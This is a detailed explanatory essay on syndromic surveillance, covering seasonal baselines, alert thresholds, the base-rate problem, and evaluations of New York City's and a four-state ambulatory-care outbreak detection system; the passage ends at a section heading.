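# Syndromic surveillance as a precedent for detecting rare outbreaks against seasonal noise

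## How syndromic surveillance tells an outbreak from the season

Syndromic surveillance is the monitoring of health data available before a diagnosis, with the aim of noticing outbreaks early. A health department might count the emergency patients who complain of vomiting each day, compare the count with what is normal for that date, and investigate when it is unusually high. A syndrome here is a group of complaints counted together regardless of cause. For example, fever with a cough usually comes from a common virus and very rarely from inhaled anthrax, but both kinds of case are included in the same count.

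Even without an outbreak, respiratory illness rises every winter and emergency rooms fill up on weekends. So the department needs a baseline, which is the count expected on a given day or week if there is no outbreak, and a threshold some distance above it. A count that crosses the threshold triggers an alert.

Definitions of syndromic surveillance vary. In *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004), a conference volume from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Kelly Henning of New York City's health department called the name imprecise because some programs track drug sales or school absences rather than syndromes. *Implementing Syndromic Surveillance* (Mandl, Overhage and colleagues, 2004) instead defines it by timing and includes any indicator that is visible before diagnoses are confirmed, which fits practice better.

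### What health departments count, and why it comes early

The standard source is the chief complaint, the hospital's short note of what is wrong when a patient arrives. Software sorts these notes into syndromes such as respiratory, gastrointestinal or rash. Health departments also count ambulance calls, calls to nurse hotlines, sales of over-the-counter drugs and absences from work or school. Henning already listed the volume of health queries on the internet as a possible source. All of these take little extra work to use because somebody already records them for another purpose.

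Syndromic signals come early because of the order in which sick people do things. Stoto (2005) describes that order in *Syndromic Surveillance*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*: people first feel ill, then stay home, then try something from the pharmacy, and eventually see a physician, who at that point finds only nonspecific symptoms. The diagnosis and the report to the health department follow days later. The case that inspired the field is Milwaukee in 1993, where *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite in the water supply, made more than 400,000 people ill. Investigators later discovered that sales of antidiarrhea drugs had more than tripled weeks before officials knew of the outbreak, but by then they knew which product and which city to look at.

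Evidence on how many days of warning syndromic surveillance gives is uneven. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026), a review of practice in several countries, gives a range of two to fourteen days ahead of laboratory reporting. It also reports that unusual sales of cough and fever remedies came about 2.8 days before the matching rise in emergency department visits. But Getsova and Rangelova picked their studies as illustrations, did not grade them for quality, and call the evidence mixed. One Japanese study they include found that pharmacy data added little for influenza.

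Early data are also less directly tied to the disease. Sales of flu medicine may rise because pharmacies are discounting it, and Stoto notes that absences can rise in pleasant spring weather. Even hospital data are imprecise. In a US test that Getsova and Rangelova cite, coded complaints identified 44% of the patients who had the illness in question and wrongly included 3% of those who did not. Those figures measure accuracy for individual patients. A daily count that misses half the cases can still rise clearly in an outbreak, provided the share it misses stays about the same.

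### From flu statistics to an early warning project

The statistical methods behind syndromic surveillance are much older than the term. *Prospective surveillance of excess mortality due to influenza in New South Wales* traces them to 1932, when Collins showed that epidemic influenza caused the extra deaths of American winters and that these deaths could therefore reveal an epidemic. Physicians seldom confirmed flu in a laboratory, and death certificates often named only the pneumonia that followed, so the excess over a normal winter was the best available measure of flu's toll, useful even if it came months late. Serfling (1963), in *Methods for current statistical analysis of excess pneumonia-influenza deaths*, turned the idea into a regression that health agencies still use.

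Daily monitoring began on a small scale in the 1990s. New York City set up a system for waterborne illness in 1995 and began tracking ambulance calls for flu-like illness in 1998 (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004, *New York City syndromic surveillance systems*). The CDC called for early detection of outbreaks in a 1998 plan, and of biological and chemical attacks in a second plan in 2000. After the anthrax letter attacks in the autumn of 2001, health departments across the United States hurried to build monitoring systems.

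Syndromic surveillance is attractive because nobody may know that a biological attack has happened until people fall ill, and treatment works best early. In 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, paid four groups to develop the method. By 2005, according to Stoto, nearly all states and large cities were at least planning a system, and the president's budget proposed over $100 million for CDC's national one, BioSense. These systems now had to detect an unfamiliar disease within days, using a method for estimating the toll of a familiar one. The anthrax letters were the first test. Only five people in the Washington area were known to have suffered health effects from exposure, but the systems there raised alerts because worried people flooded the emergency rooms to be checked.

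### Building the baseline

Pelat, Boëlle and colleagues (2007), in *Online detection and quantification of epidemics*, give the usual recipe, which descends from Serfling's.

The analyst first chooses training data, typically the last five years for flu deaths. Using more years improves the estimate of the seasonal pattern but makes the baseline reflect recent reporting practices less closely. One year is the minimum, and Pelat and colleagues recommend at least two or three.

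Analysts then have to remove past epidemics from the training data, because a curve fitted to flu epidemics would treat them as normal. No method does this cleanly for a disease that returns every winter. Some analysts delete December to April. Others drop the highest values. *Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods*, a French study of the 2015/16 season, keeps only the weeks below the 85th percentile. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* (2026), which covers 11.2 million hospital discharges in Ecuador, fits the curve to every week, removes the weeks that lie far above it, fits again, and repeats this for three rounds.

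To the remaining weeks the analyst fits this equation:

$$Y(t) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 t + \gamma \cos\frac{2\pi t}{n} + \delta \sin\frac{2\pi t}{n} + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $Y(t)$ is the count in week $t$ and $n$ is the number of weeks in a year, about 52.18. The constant $\alpha_0$ sets the general level, and $\alpha_1 t$ lets that level drift, for example as more hospitals start reporting. The cosine and sine terms each complete one cycle a year and add up to a single wave of amplitude $\sqrt{\gamma^2+\delta^2}$, with a peak date set by the balance between $\gamma$ and $\delta$. The coefficients are fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squares of $\varepsilon(t)$, the gaps between curve and counts. Many versions add a second pair of terms with a six-month cycle, so that the winter peak and summer trough can have different shapes. When counts are small, Pelat and colleagues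 advise Poisson regression, which is better suited to whole numbers near zero.

The threshold is based on the gaps between the observed counts and the baseline. If these gaps follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, 95% of ordinary weeks lie below the baseline plus $1.645\sigma$. This upper 95% limit is the usual threshold, and CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes the same multiple for deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Because 5% of ordinary weeks, or 2.6 a year, will cross this threshold by chance, many systems wait for confirmation. *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care from 1984 to 2017 in France* sets a lower threshold, the upper 90% limit, but declares an epidemic only after two consecutive weeks above it.

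For daily data, the analyst also adds a coefficient for each day of the week, because emergency rooms see more flu patients on weekends, when other clinics are closed. If Saturdays bring twelve extra visits on average, Saturday's baseline goes up by twelve. Holidays and the days just after them get their own coefficients. Without these corrections, a system would raise alerts on busy Saturdays and miss a real increase on a quiet Wednesday.

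All of these choices affect the result, but they matter less in retrospective analysis. Pelat and colleagues fitted nine versions of the curve to French deaths from 1968 to 1999, and the estimates of total excess deaths ranged from 82,465 to 88,442, a spread of about 7%. Live detection is more sensitive to them, because the analyst has to extend the curve into a future year. For this purpose, their tool allows only a straight-line trend.

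### Why an early or large flu season crosses the threshold

The wave in the equation has the same height and peak date every year, but influenza epidemics vary in size and timing.

An invented series averages 100 visits a week over the year, peaks at 130 in mid-January, and has a $\sigma$ of 10. Its threshold is about 146 in mid-January and about 130 nine weeks earlier, in mid-November. A week with 140 visits therefore raises an alert in November but not in January, even if every patient has the same ordinary flu. A week with 160 visits raises an alert on any date, so a large flu season can trigger one without coming early.

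How often this happens depends on whether the analyst keeps past epidemics in the training data. If the analyst removes them, the baseline describes a winter without flu, and nearly every flu season will cross it. Serfling wanted this because he set out to measure the excess. Someone looking for anthrax could keep the flu winters in, so that a typical season stays under the line and only early or large ones cross it. But the line is then high all winter, and Stoto notes that this would make an attack with flu-like symptoms harder to see.

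Two recent American seasons show both kinds of crossing. CDC's measure here is influenza-like illness (ILI), the share of outpatient visits for a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat, with no laboratory test. Its baseline is a flat line with no wave in it. CDC averages the share over weeks with little flu in the last three seasons and adds two standard deviations, which gave 3.1% nationally for 2025–26. (Regional lines ran from 2.0% around Kansas and Iowa to 4.5% around New York, so a reading of 3% means opposite things in the two places.)

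*Tracking US flu cases in maps and charts* (Nakajima, 2026) reports that the rate of visits for flu-like illness that winter was the highest since CDC's network began collecting data in 1997. Severe illness did not set a record, however. In early January the cumulative hospitalization rate was only the third highest for that point in the season since 2010–11, according to *Flu-like illness reaches highest level in the US in 25 years* (Goodman, 2026). The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers, whom Goodman interviewed, attributed the intensity to a new strain that was different enough from earlier ones to get around people's immunity.

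The next season started early. In the week ending November 21, 2026, ILI accounted for 4.2% of visits, the third week in a row above the 2.9% baseline, according to International Business Times' *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. CDC's preliminary severity rating was still low for every age group, and HealthDay's *Flu Season Arrived Early, And Thanksgiving Could Speed It Up* (2026) cautioned that an early start does not mean a worse season. In both years, ILI rose above the baseline because illness had increased, but it took laboratory tests to establish that the illness was flu.

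### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of outbreaks that raise an alert. The alert rate is the share of days on which a series crosses its threshold although there is no outbreak; Stoto calls this the false-positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a real outbreak. Timeliness is the delay between the start of an outbreak and the first alert. A health department cares whether that alert comes before a physician's phone call.

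Lowering the threshold catches more outbreaks, and catches them sooner, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary days. Analysts can partly avoid this tradeoff by pooling a week of data, which smooths out chance variation but delays the alert by up to a week. Pooling data from several hospitals makes an outbreak easier to detect if the extra patients are spread across the city, but hides it if they all go to one hospital.

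Stoto describes a comparison in which four research teams ran their algorithms on 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas. A separate team had identified eight respiratory and seven gastrointestinal outbreaks in the data. Each team's best algorithms found all eight respiratory outbreaks, two teams typically on the first day and two about three days later. They typically found six of the seven gastrointestinal outbreaks. The algorithms were set to allow a false alarm every two to six weeks, or roughly 9 to 26 a year. Detection would have been worse with a higher threshold.

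Small outbreaks are even harder to detect. In a simulation of flu symptoms at a typical urban hospital, researchers added nine extra cases over two days, which tripled the usual daily number, and the alarm went off only about half the time. When they spread eighteen cases over nine days, the alarm was no more likely to have gone off by the ninth day. Detection was this poor even outside the flu season, with the threshold at its lower setting.

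One way to do better is to count something rarer. Fever with a rash is uncommon and suggests early smallpox, so a handful of cases would stand out. But this count is useful for little besides smallpox, and the designer has to guess the disease in advance.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a low alert rate produces mostly false alerts when the thing sought is rare. Take one daily series with an alert rate of 0.01. Over a year it gives 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alerts. Suppose that a real outbreak happens once in ten years and that the system catches half of them. That makes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 true alerts a year, and the positive predictive value is

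$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 3.65} \approx 0.014$$

About 1.4% of alerts are real, or one for every 73 false ones. Even if the system caught every outbreak, only 2.7% would be real. Cutting the alert rate tenfold without losing sensitivity would raise the figure to 12%, but the usual way to cut the alert rate is to raise the threshold, which also lowers sensitivity.

*Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* (Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues, 2014) gives a method that shows where the number comes from. The odds of an outbreak before looking at the data are multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is the probability of the observation during an outbreak divided by its probability without one. For the series above, an alert has a strength of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, which is fairly strong evidence. But the odds that an outbreak begins on any given day are about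 1 to 3,650, so an alert raises them to only about 1 to 73.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of systems. Stoto imagines a system in each of the roughly 3,000 counties of the United States, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm per county every thousand days. The country would then have about three false alarms a day. He expects a real system to analyze ten or more series, and ten per county, each with the same false-positive rate, would produce about thirty false alarms a day.

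Each alarm takes work to check. If a hospital reports 55 patients with flu-like illness where 50 were expected, nobody can tell which five are the excess, so investigators have to look into all 55. Too many false alarms also lead responders to stop taking alarms seriously.

Whether a 1.4% probability of an outbreak is too low for an alert depends on the response the alert triggers. Andersson and colleagues estimated the costs for West Nile virus in French horses, using simulated outbreaks and expert estimates of losses. Control measures cost €0.5 million when there was no outbreak. In a small autumn outbreak, they reduced the loss from €5.1 million to €3.9 million, so acting is worthwhile once the probability of an outbreak passes about 29%. They saved more in a large spring outbreak, which lowered the threshold to about 12%. A probability of 1.4% is far below both thresholds, but it may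 well justify a phone call to the hospital, which costs almost nothing.

The same study adjusts both the baseline and the starting odds of an outbreak for the season. Because mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, it sets those odds at about 1 to 1,000 in winter and 1 to 60 in spring. Five horses with neurological symptoms justified action in late June but not in the first week of January.

### Two rival aims

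Syndromic surveillance can use the same counts to warn of rare events or to follow expected epidemics, and its supporters have tended to claim it does both. The base-rate arithmetic applies fully only to rare events. Flu comes every winter, so when a flu series crosses its alert threshold in December, the alert is almost certainly right. A department that tracks flu wants to know when the season has begun and how large it is. A delay of a few days does little harm, so the department can add up a whole week of data before checking it.

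Whether an alert counts as a success therefore depends on what the surveillance is meant to detect. An alert at the start of flu season is correct for someone tracking flu but a false alarm for someone watching for anthrax.

Researchers in the field soon saw that warning of rare events was the more doubtful aim. Henning wrote in 2004 that nobody knew whether the method could detect a terrorist outbreak sooner than traditional reporting, and that it was unlikely to detect a single case of any disease. She expected it to be useful for tracking the size and spread of a known outbreak. Stoto thought it might prove most useful for detecting the annual arrival of influenza. He doubted its value for early warning because a small attack stays below the detection threshold for days, while a very large one fills emergency rooms and is obvious without an algorithm, so the method may give early warning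 only for a narrow range of attack sizes. Tracking seasonal flu accurately for years does not show how wide that range is.

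## New York City's emergency department system, 2001 to 2004

From November 2001, New York City's health department analyzed counts of visits to the city's emergency departments every day, hoping to detect a biological attack or a contaminated water supply and also to see when the winter viruses arrived. Its staff then reviewed the alerts and published their findings, which few health departments had done at the time.

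The system replaced one that the city improvised after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it placed staff in emergency departments to collect data. Das, Weiss and colleagues reported in 2003 that the earlier system produced 8 citywide and 25 local alerts, detected no outbreaks, and required more resources than the city could sustain. It also missed the New Yorkers who caught skin anthrax from contaminated letters in autumn 2001. Most of them never went to an emergency department, according to *Value of 'syndromic surveillance' for bioterrorism unclear from post-Sep 11 experience*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP.

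### From a complaint to a count

Shortly after midnight, each hospital sent the health department a file on the previous day's emergency department patients. The file gave the time of each visit and the patient's age, sex, home zip code and chief complaint, but no names. That morning an analyst collected the files on a laptop, called any hospital whose file had not arrived by 10 a.m., and usually finished the analysis by 1 p.m. A visit therefore entered the count about a day after it happened. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes this routine and the first year's results.

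The software searches each complaint for strings of letters, including common misspellings, and puts the visit into exactly one category. If a complaint fits several, the software uses the first match in this order: common cold, sepsis or dead on arrival, respiratory, diarrhea, fever, rash, asthma, vomiting, other. The woman with the cough and fever is counted under respiratory, not fever. If she had also mentioned a stuffy nose, the software would have put her under common cold, a category meant to keep ordinary colds out of the respiratory count. About 4% of complaints were blank or too vague to use.

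The department watched four of these categories closely. Respiratory illness and fever were its main concern for bioterrorism. It counted them only in people aged 13 and over, because they account for a third of younger children's emergency visits and including those visits would have produced more false alerts. It counted diarrhea and vomiting at all ages because contaminated food or water could affect anyone.

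### The temporal and spatial scans

New York's system was new, so analysts did not have five years of data to fit a seasonal curve. They used the previous two weeks as the baseline instead.

The department ran a citywide temporal scan. It took the ratio of syndrome visits to all other visits over the last one, two and three days and compared each with the ratio over a two-week baseline. The ratio helped on days when some hospitals failed to report, since their patients dropped out of both numbers. Because the baseline rose with the season, the scan did not flag a slow rise over several months, but it still responded when flu arrived within a few days.

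The software scores each increase by how far the data depart from what would be expected if nothing had changed. It keeps the highest score from the three windows, then generates 999 random datasets with no real increase and scores them the same way. If the real score ranks roughly among the top ten of the thousand, its p-value is below 0.01 and the system raises an alert. The longer windows can detect proportionally smaller increases. The only one-day respiratory alert of the first year involved 283 visits against an expected 224, an excess of 26%. The thirteen three-day alerts averaged 1,107 visits against an expected 984, an excess of about 12%.

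The spatial scan looks for clusters, either around hospitals or around the zip codes where patients live. Some neighborhoods always send more people with coughs to the emergency room than others, so the scan calculates an expected count for each area from the area's own history:

$$E = T \times \frac{S_{\text{city}}}{T_{\text{city}}} \times \frac{S_{\text{base}}/T_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{city,base}}/T_{\text{city,base}}}$$

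$S$ is the number of visits with the syndrome, and $T$ is the number of all visits. The terms marked "base" cover a 14-day baseline that ends two days before the day being tested, and the others cover that day. The first two factors give the number of syndrome visits the area would have if it matched the rest of the city. The last factor adjusts for how the area usually compares with the city.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 200 visits a day. During the baseline, respiratory complaints made up 6% of its visits and 5% of the city's, so the last factor is 1.2. If the city's share is still 5% on the day being tested, the expected count is 200 × 0.05 × 1.2 = 12. If flu has doubled the city's share to 10%, the expected count doubles to 24, and 24 respiratory patients at the hospital would be normal. The adjustment cancels out seasonal increases across the city, but it also means that the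 spatial scan cannot detect anything that affects all neighborhoods equally. Only the temporal scan can.

The software then tries groups of neighboring hospitals or zip codes and scores each group by

$$\left(\frac{O_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}}\right)^{O_{\text{in}}} \left(\frac{O_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{out}}}\right)^{O_{\text{out}}}$$

where $O$ is the observed count and $E$ the expected count, inside and outside the group. The exponents give more weight to larger counts, so 20 cases where 10 were likely score much higher than 2 cases where 1 was. Again, the best score has to beat nearly all of 999 random datasets.

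### What an alert set off

With a threshold of p below 0.01, each analysis should produce one false alert every 100 days. The department ran twelve analyses a day, scanning each of the four syndromes citywide, by hospital and by zip code, so chance alone would produce about 44 false alerts a year. Heffernan and colleagues say they chose the threshold to keep the number of investigations sustainable, and they regard such a choice as partly operational. A department with twice the staff could have justified a less strict threshold with the same data.

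Staff began an investigation by reading the list of patients behind the alert. Sometimes this was enough to explain it, for example when the software had counted "denies fever" as fever. Otherwise they called the emergency department to ask whether anyone had noticed anything unusual, and they could request the complaints recorded since midnight to see whether the increase was continuing. Most hospitals supplied these by photocopying a paper logbook, blacking out the names and faxing the pages.

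An alert in March 2003 took much more work to investigate. On March 12 the World Health Organization had issued a global warning about an unexplained pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Four days later the spatial scan detected a cluster of 23 fever patients, against an expected 7.4, at two hospitals in a predominantly Asian part of New York. *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, by Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues, describes the investigation. A physician telephoned 16 patients and reached five, all of whom were getting better. One of the five had gone to the hospital because of the news about SARS. Staff visited the hospital that had most of the extra cases on two days, read 16 medical records and interviewed two patients' families. They found no links between the patients and no evidence of SARS, and they never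 learned whether the cluster was a small outbreak or due to chance.

The cause of a stomach illness alert was hard to identify because patients had usually gone home before the alert appeared, and emergency physicians rarely ordered tests that would not change the treatment. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, 2005) describes an attempt to collect specimens through outpatient clinics instead. After vomiting and diarrhea rose citywide on February 16 and 17, 2004, the city health department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics. Clinics and parents returned specimens from ten children, but many of the specimens were unusable. A state laboratory tested five for viruses and found norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhea, in four. The results came back on March 24, about five weeks after the alert.

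When the first checks were inconclusive, staff often waited to see whether the alert returned the next day, because waiting took fewer resources than investigating further. This gave up some of the speed for which the city had built the system.

### The first year's alerts

Between November 15, 2001, and November 14, 2002, 39 emergency departments reported 2.5 million visits, an estimated 75% of the city's total. Heffernan and colleagues counted the following alerts:

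| Scan | Respiratory | Fever | Diarrhea | Vomiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citywide | 22 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| By hospital | 11 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| By home zip code | 4 | 14 | 10 | 11 |

Chance alone would put three or four alerts in every cell. Only the zip code scan for respiratory illness came close to that.

Of the 86 citywide alerts, 71 (83%) coincided with seasonal illness. Fourteen of the 22 respiratory alerts and 21 of the 22 fever alerts came during peak flu activity. Fifteen of the 18 diarrhea alerts and 21 of the 24 vomiting alerts came during three waves of stomach illness, which the department attributed to norovirus and, in young children, to rotavirus.

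But the 83% counts the same events many times. A single rise in visits can trigger alerts on several consecutive days and in more than one syndrome, so the 71 alerts correspond to only a few seasonal waves. The other 15 alerts fall into about eight separate episodes. Two of those coincided with a rise in asthma, and most of the others have no known cause. Someone deciding whether to investigate a new episode could therefore be much less confident that it was seasonal than the 83% suggests.

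The system's best result came on December 25, 2001, when respiratory visits crossed the citywide threshold. Alerts for respiratory illness and fever continued over the next six days. Positive laboratory flu tests began to rise two weeks after the first alert, and reports of flu-like illness from the physicians who track it for the city rose a week after that. Closed clinics may have contributed to the Christmas Day figure, but flu had clearly arrived. When the department later arranged the laboratory results by the date on which patients fell ill, the rise in influenza A coincided with the alerts. The emergency department data had shown the same wave sooner because they took only a day to arrive.

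The spatial scans produced 43 alerts for respiratory illness and fever, 25 by hospital and 18 by zip code. Heffernan and colleagues write that they would have expected only 7 (2 syndromes × 365 days × 0.01). That figure seems to apply to one scan, and chance would produce about 15 alerts across both. The observed number is still almost three times as high, which suggests that visits to individual hospitals fluctuate more from day to day than the random datasets do.

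The seasonal adjustment apparently worked for the respiratory and fever syndromes, because the scans raised 21 alerts from October to March and 22 from April to September. It worked less well for stomach illness, with 36 alerts in the colder months and 19 in the warmer ones. None of the respiratory or fever clusters lasted more than a day in the same place, and investigators could not confirm any of them as an outbreak. Heffernan and colleagues left open whether the clusters were real local outbreaks, noise or something else.

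### Forty-nine outbreaks without an alert

The first year had few confirmed local outbreaks to check the alerts against. Balter and colleagues therefore reviewed diarrhea and vomiting alerts from the 33 months ending in August 2004 and compared them with outbreaks of stomach illness the health department had learned of in other ways.

The system produced 98 citywide and 138 spatial alerts. Of the citywide alerts, 73 came during the yearly norovirus and rotavirus outbreaks. Outside those periods, the health department believed that only one citywide increase was real, a rise in diarrhea after the August 2003 blackout, when refrigerators across the city lost power. It could not connect any of the spatial alerts to an outbreak. Some of these clusters may still have been small outbreaks, since staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing and emergency room charts seldom record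 what a patient ate.

The comparison in the other direction is firmer. The department had investigated 49 stomach outbreaks in the same period, each with ten or more people ill, and the system had raised no alert at the time of any of them. Balter and colleagues give these reasons:

| Why there was no alert | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency department | 36 |
| Many patients were visitors who fell ill after leaving the city | 2 |
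| Patients went to city hospitals outside the system | 3 |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Hospitals recorded a group code such as "school incident" | 2 |
| A combination of problems at the hospitals | 2 |
| Patients went to city hospitals, no specific reason given | 1 |

The system detected none of the 49 outbreaks, but in 38 of them few or no patients went to a New York emergency department. A better threshold or formula could therefore have caught at most some of the other 11, and in at least three of those the patients had gone to hospitals that did not send data. The main weakness was the choice of data, because adults with a stomach bug usually stay at home. Balter and colleagues could not make the same comparison for respiratory illness, because traditional reporting turns up fewer local respiratory outbreaks.

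A nursing home outbreak in December 2002 shows how the system could miss patients who went to a participating hospital. Of 320 residents, 80 had stomach illness, and the home reportedly sent 15 of them to one such hospital on December 1. When no alert appeared, Steiner-Sichel and colleagues obtained 13 of the 15 charts. Four of these patients had come over the following two days, and two of the other nine had come because of a heart rhythm problem or fainting. The remaining seven had come on December 1 with stomach illness, but the hospital had copied the ambulance service's call types, such as "sick" or "multiple casualty incident," into the complaint field. None of these included vomiting or diarrhea, so the software counted none of the patients. The health department knew about the outbreak because the home's director had called.

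### The school outbreak and the cost of finer groups

One outbreak did produce a large, sudden group of emergency patients, when about 150 children at a grade school fell ill and 65 of them went to the same emergency department. All the patients investigators later interviewed had vomited, and three quarters had diarrhea. The hospital was not part of the surveillance system, but a physician there reported the outbreak the day it happened. The health department later obtained the hospital's records and reran its daily analysis with them included.

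On the first day, the zip code scan found six cases of diarrhea around the school against an expected 0.2 (p < 0.001). The hospital scan found 29 cases against an expected 16 (p = 0.08), so it would not have raised an alert. There were no alerts on the second day. Heffernan and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same outbreak, concluded that the system would have detected it if the hospital had participated. Balter and colleagues doubted that anyone would have followed up the zip code alert. They rank it 25th of the 138 spatial clusters by number of excess cases, apparently counting from the smallest, because it had about six excess cases and such clusters had averaged 11 to 18 in the first year.

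The zip code cluster was among the least likely to arise by chance, but investigators also considered the number of extra patients, and six seemed like few. Counting every threshold crossing as a detection can therefore overstate sensitivity, because this cluster would count as a success even though the department would probably have done nothing.

The routine analysis was also poorly suited to this outbreak. It split one cluster into two smaller ones by counting some children as diarrhea cases and others as vomiting cases, and it combined the children with patients of all ages. Stratification, or splitting a count by place, age or another group so that a small increase stands out, gave a much clearer result. When the department analyzed only children aged 5 to 17, it got two alerts on the first day and three on the second. One was for seven diarrhea cases at the hospital level, where one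 was expected.

Nobody knows in advance which group an outbreak will affect, so the department would have had to run the finer analysis for every group every day. Balter and colleagues simulated this with four age groups and three categories of illness (diarrhea, vomiting, and the two combined). It would have added 296 alerts a year to the roughly 86 that the existing system was producing for stomach illness, more than quadrupling the total.

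The extra alerts would have been of very little use. Patients from only eleven of the outbreaks went to city emergency departments, or four outbreaks a year. Even if the finer analysis had caught all eleven, which is unlikely given the missing hospitals and miscoded complaints, staff would have had to check 74 additional alerts for each outbreak found. The department already knew of these outbreaks from other reports. This is the base-rate problem again, because stratification increases the number of analyses faster than the number of outbreaks there are to find.

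### What the system did well

Heffernan and colleagues put the department's direct costs for the system at $130,000 a year, or less than two cents per resident, to cover 40 hospitals and more than eight million people. Routine work on the alerts can also take little time. In neighboring Westchester County, Terry, of the county health department, reported that nine employees together spent about three hours a week on a similar system, although that system identified no outbreak of communicable disease in its first nine months.

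The system also gave the health department earlier notice of the norovirus season than it had ever had. In the autumn of 2002, citywide alerts for diarrhea and vomiting came before most of the reports from nursing homes and other institutions. On November 13 the department asked physicians to test more patients and to remind people to wash their hands and stay home when ill. By mid-January it had received reports of 66 outbreaks consistent with norovirus, affecting about 1,700 people. Nobody had measured whether the warning prevented any illness, and Balter and colleagues point out that little can be done against norovirus beyond hygiene. Early notice of flu is more useful because people can still get vaccinated.

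Finally, the department could use the counts to reassure the public after alarming events. It did so during the anthrax attacks and again during the 2004 Republican National Convention, when it could report that emergency rooms were not seeing an unusual number of sick people. According to Steiner-Sichel and colleagues, an important part of the reassurance during the SARS scare was that the increase did not continue.

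A day without an alert is less reassuring if the system can miss a large outbreak. *A test of syndromic surveillance using a severe acute respiratory syndrome model* (Wallace, Arquilla and colleagues, 2009) reports on a drill in which 44 volunteers posed as SARS patients at three New York hospitals. The health department received 42 of their records. Its software classed 20 as respiratory and 4 as fever or flu, and put the rest in other categories, including three under common cold. Respiratory visits rose, but not unusually compared with the previous two weeks, and the scans raised no alert.

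The first year's alerts suggest why. The one-day citywide respiratory alert involved 59 extra visits, and respiratory clusters at the hospital level averaged 27, whereas the drill added 20 across three hospitals. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a 2017 study of New York's system, notes that most earlier evaluations of other detection methods found them good at detecting large, rapid increases but less successful with small ones. A day without alerts was therefore good evidence that hundreds of extra patients had not turned up, but several dozen people with SARS could have gone to the city's emergency rooms without triggering an alert.

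## Field trials in four US states and Ontario

Balter and colleagues reviewed New York's stomach illness alerts too late to check most of them. In a prospective trial, researchers fix the threshold in advance and health departments follow up each alert as it arrives, while patients can still remember what they ate and give a specimen.

An earlier study from Minnesota shows that a match between an alert and an outbreak in old data can mean little. In *Ambulatory-Care Diagnoses as Potential Indicators of Outbreaks of Gastrointestinal Illness* (2005), Yih, Abrams and colleagues analyzed two years of doctors' diagnoses from HealthPartners, a health plan with 240,000 members, as if the diagnoses were arriving day by day. They compared the alerts with 110 outbreaks of stomach illness that the state health department had recorded. An alert counted as a match if it was within 5 km of an outbreak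 and came between a week before the first known exposure and a week after the investigation began.

At the lowest threshold, which chance alone should cross once every two weeks, 17 of the 58 alerts matched an outbreak, and 14 of the 110 outbreaks had a match, for an apparent sensitivity of 13%. Chance would have produced about 52 alerts in 104 weeks. When the researchers shuffled the dates and places of the alerts 999 times, the real alerts did not match outbreaks significantly more often than the shuffled ones. Three matches involved alerts expected by chance no more than once every six months. The health department ruled out all three matches because it knew the circumstances of the outbreaks and how few of the patients had seen a doctor.

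Some of the unmatched alerts may have been real outbreaks that the health department had missed, but checking would have required interviews and specimens, and it was years too late to get either. Yih and colleagues concluded that the system needed a live test.

### How the four-state system looked for clusters

Much the same team ran that test in 2007 and 2008, in greater Boston, Minneapolis-St. Paul, the Austin area of Texas, and San Mateo County in California. The data came from ambulatory care (visits to doctors' offices and clinics). Each day the participating health-care organizations sorted the diagnosis codes in their electronic records into ten syndromes and sent out the number of new episodes of illness by home zip code. Yih, Fuller and colleagues describe the setup and the first eight months in *Evaluating Syndromic Signals from Ambulatory Care Data in Four States* (2007). The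 system covered only these organizations' patients. The Minnesota organization was again HealthPartners, which had covered about 8% of the Minneapolis-St. Paul population in the earlier study.

The detection method was the space-time permutation scan, a relative of New York's spatial scan. It works out how many cases to expect in an area from the cases themselves:

$$E = \frac{C_{\text{area}} \times C_{\text{days}}}{C}$$

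$C_{\text{area}}$ is the number of cases in the area over the whole data period, $C_{\text{days}}$ is the number in the whole region on the days being tested, and $C$ is the total number of cases in the region over the whole data period. Suppose an area had 300 of the region's 15,000 respiratory cases over the past year, or 2%. If the region had 400 cases in the last week, we would expect the area to have had 2% of them, or 8.

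The software tries many combinations of area and days. Each combination is like a cylinder standing on a map. Its circular base covers a group of zip codes, and its height is the number of recent days. In this trial, the circle could cover up to half the population and the cylinder could be up to 14 days tall. As in New York, the software compares the best score with those from random datasets. To make each dataset, it keeps every case in its zip code but randomly shuffles the dates among the cases, which breaks up any real cluster.

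This method needs only a year of past data and no population figures. Like New York's spatial scan, it cannot detect a rise that affects the whole region evenly. The four-state system had no second scan for such rises, so the trial tested only its ability to detect local clusters.

The researchers measured how unusual a cluster was by its recurrence interval, which is 1 divided by the p-value. A p-value of 0.001, for example, gives a recurrence interval of 1,000 days. Health departments received an e-mail when a cluster had at least three cases and a recurrence interval above 365 days.

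### Seventeen alert groups and 124 known clusters

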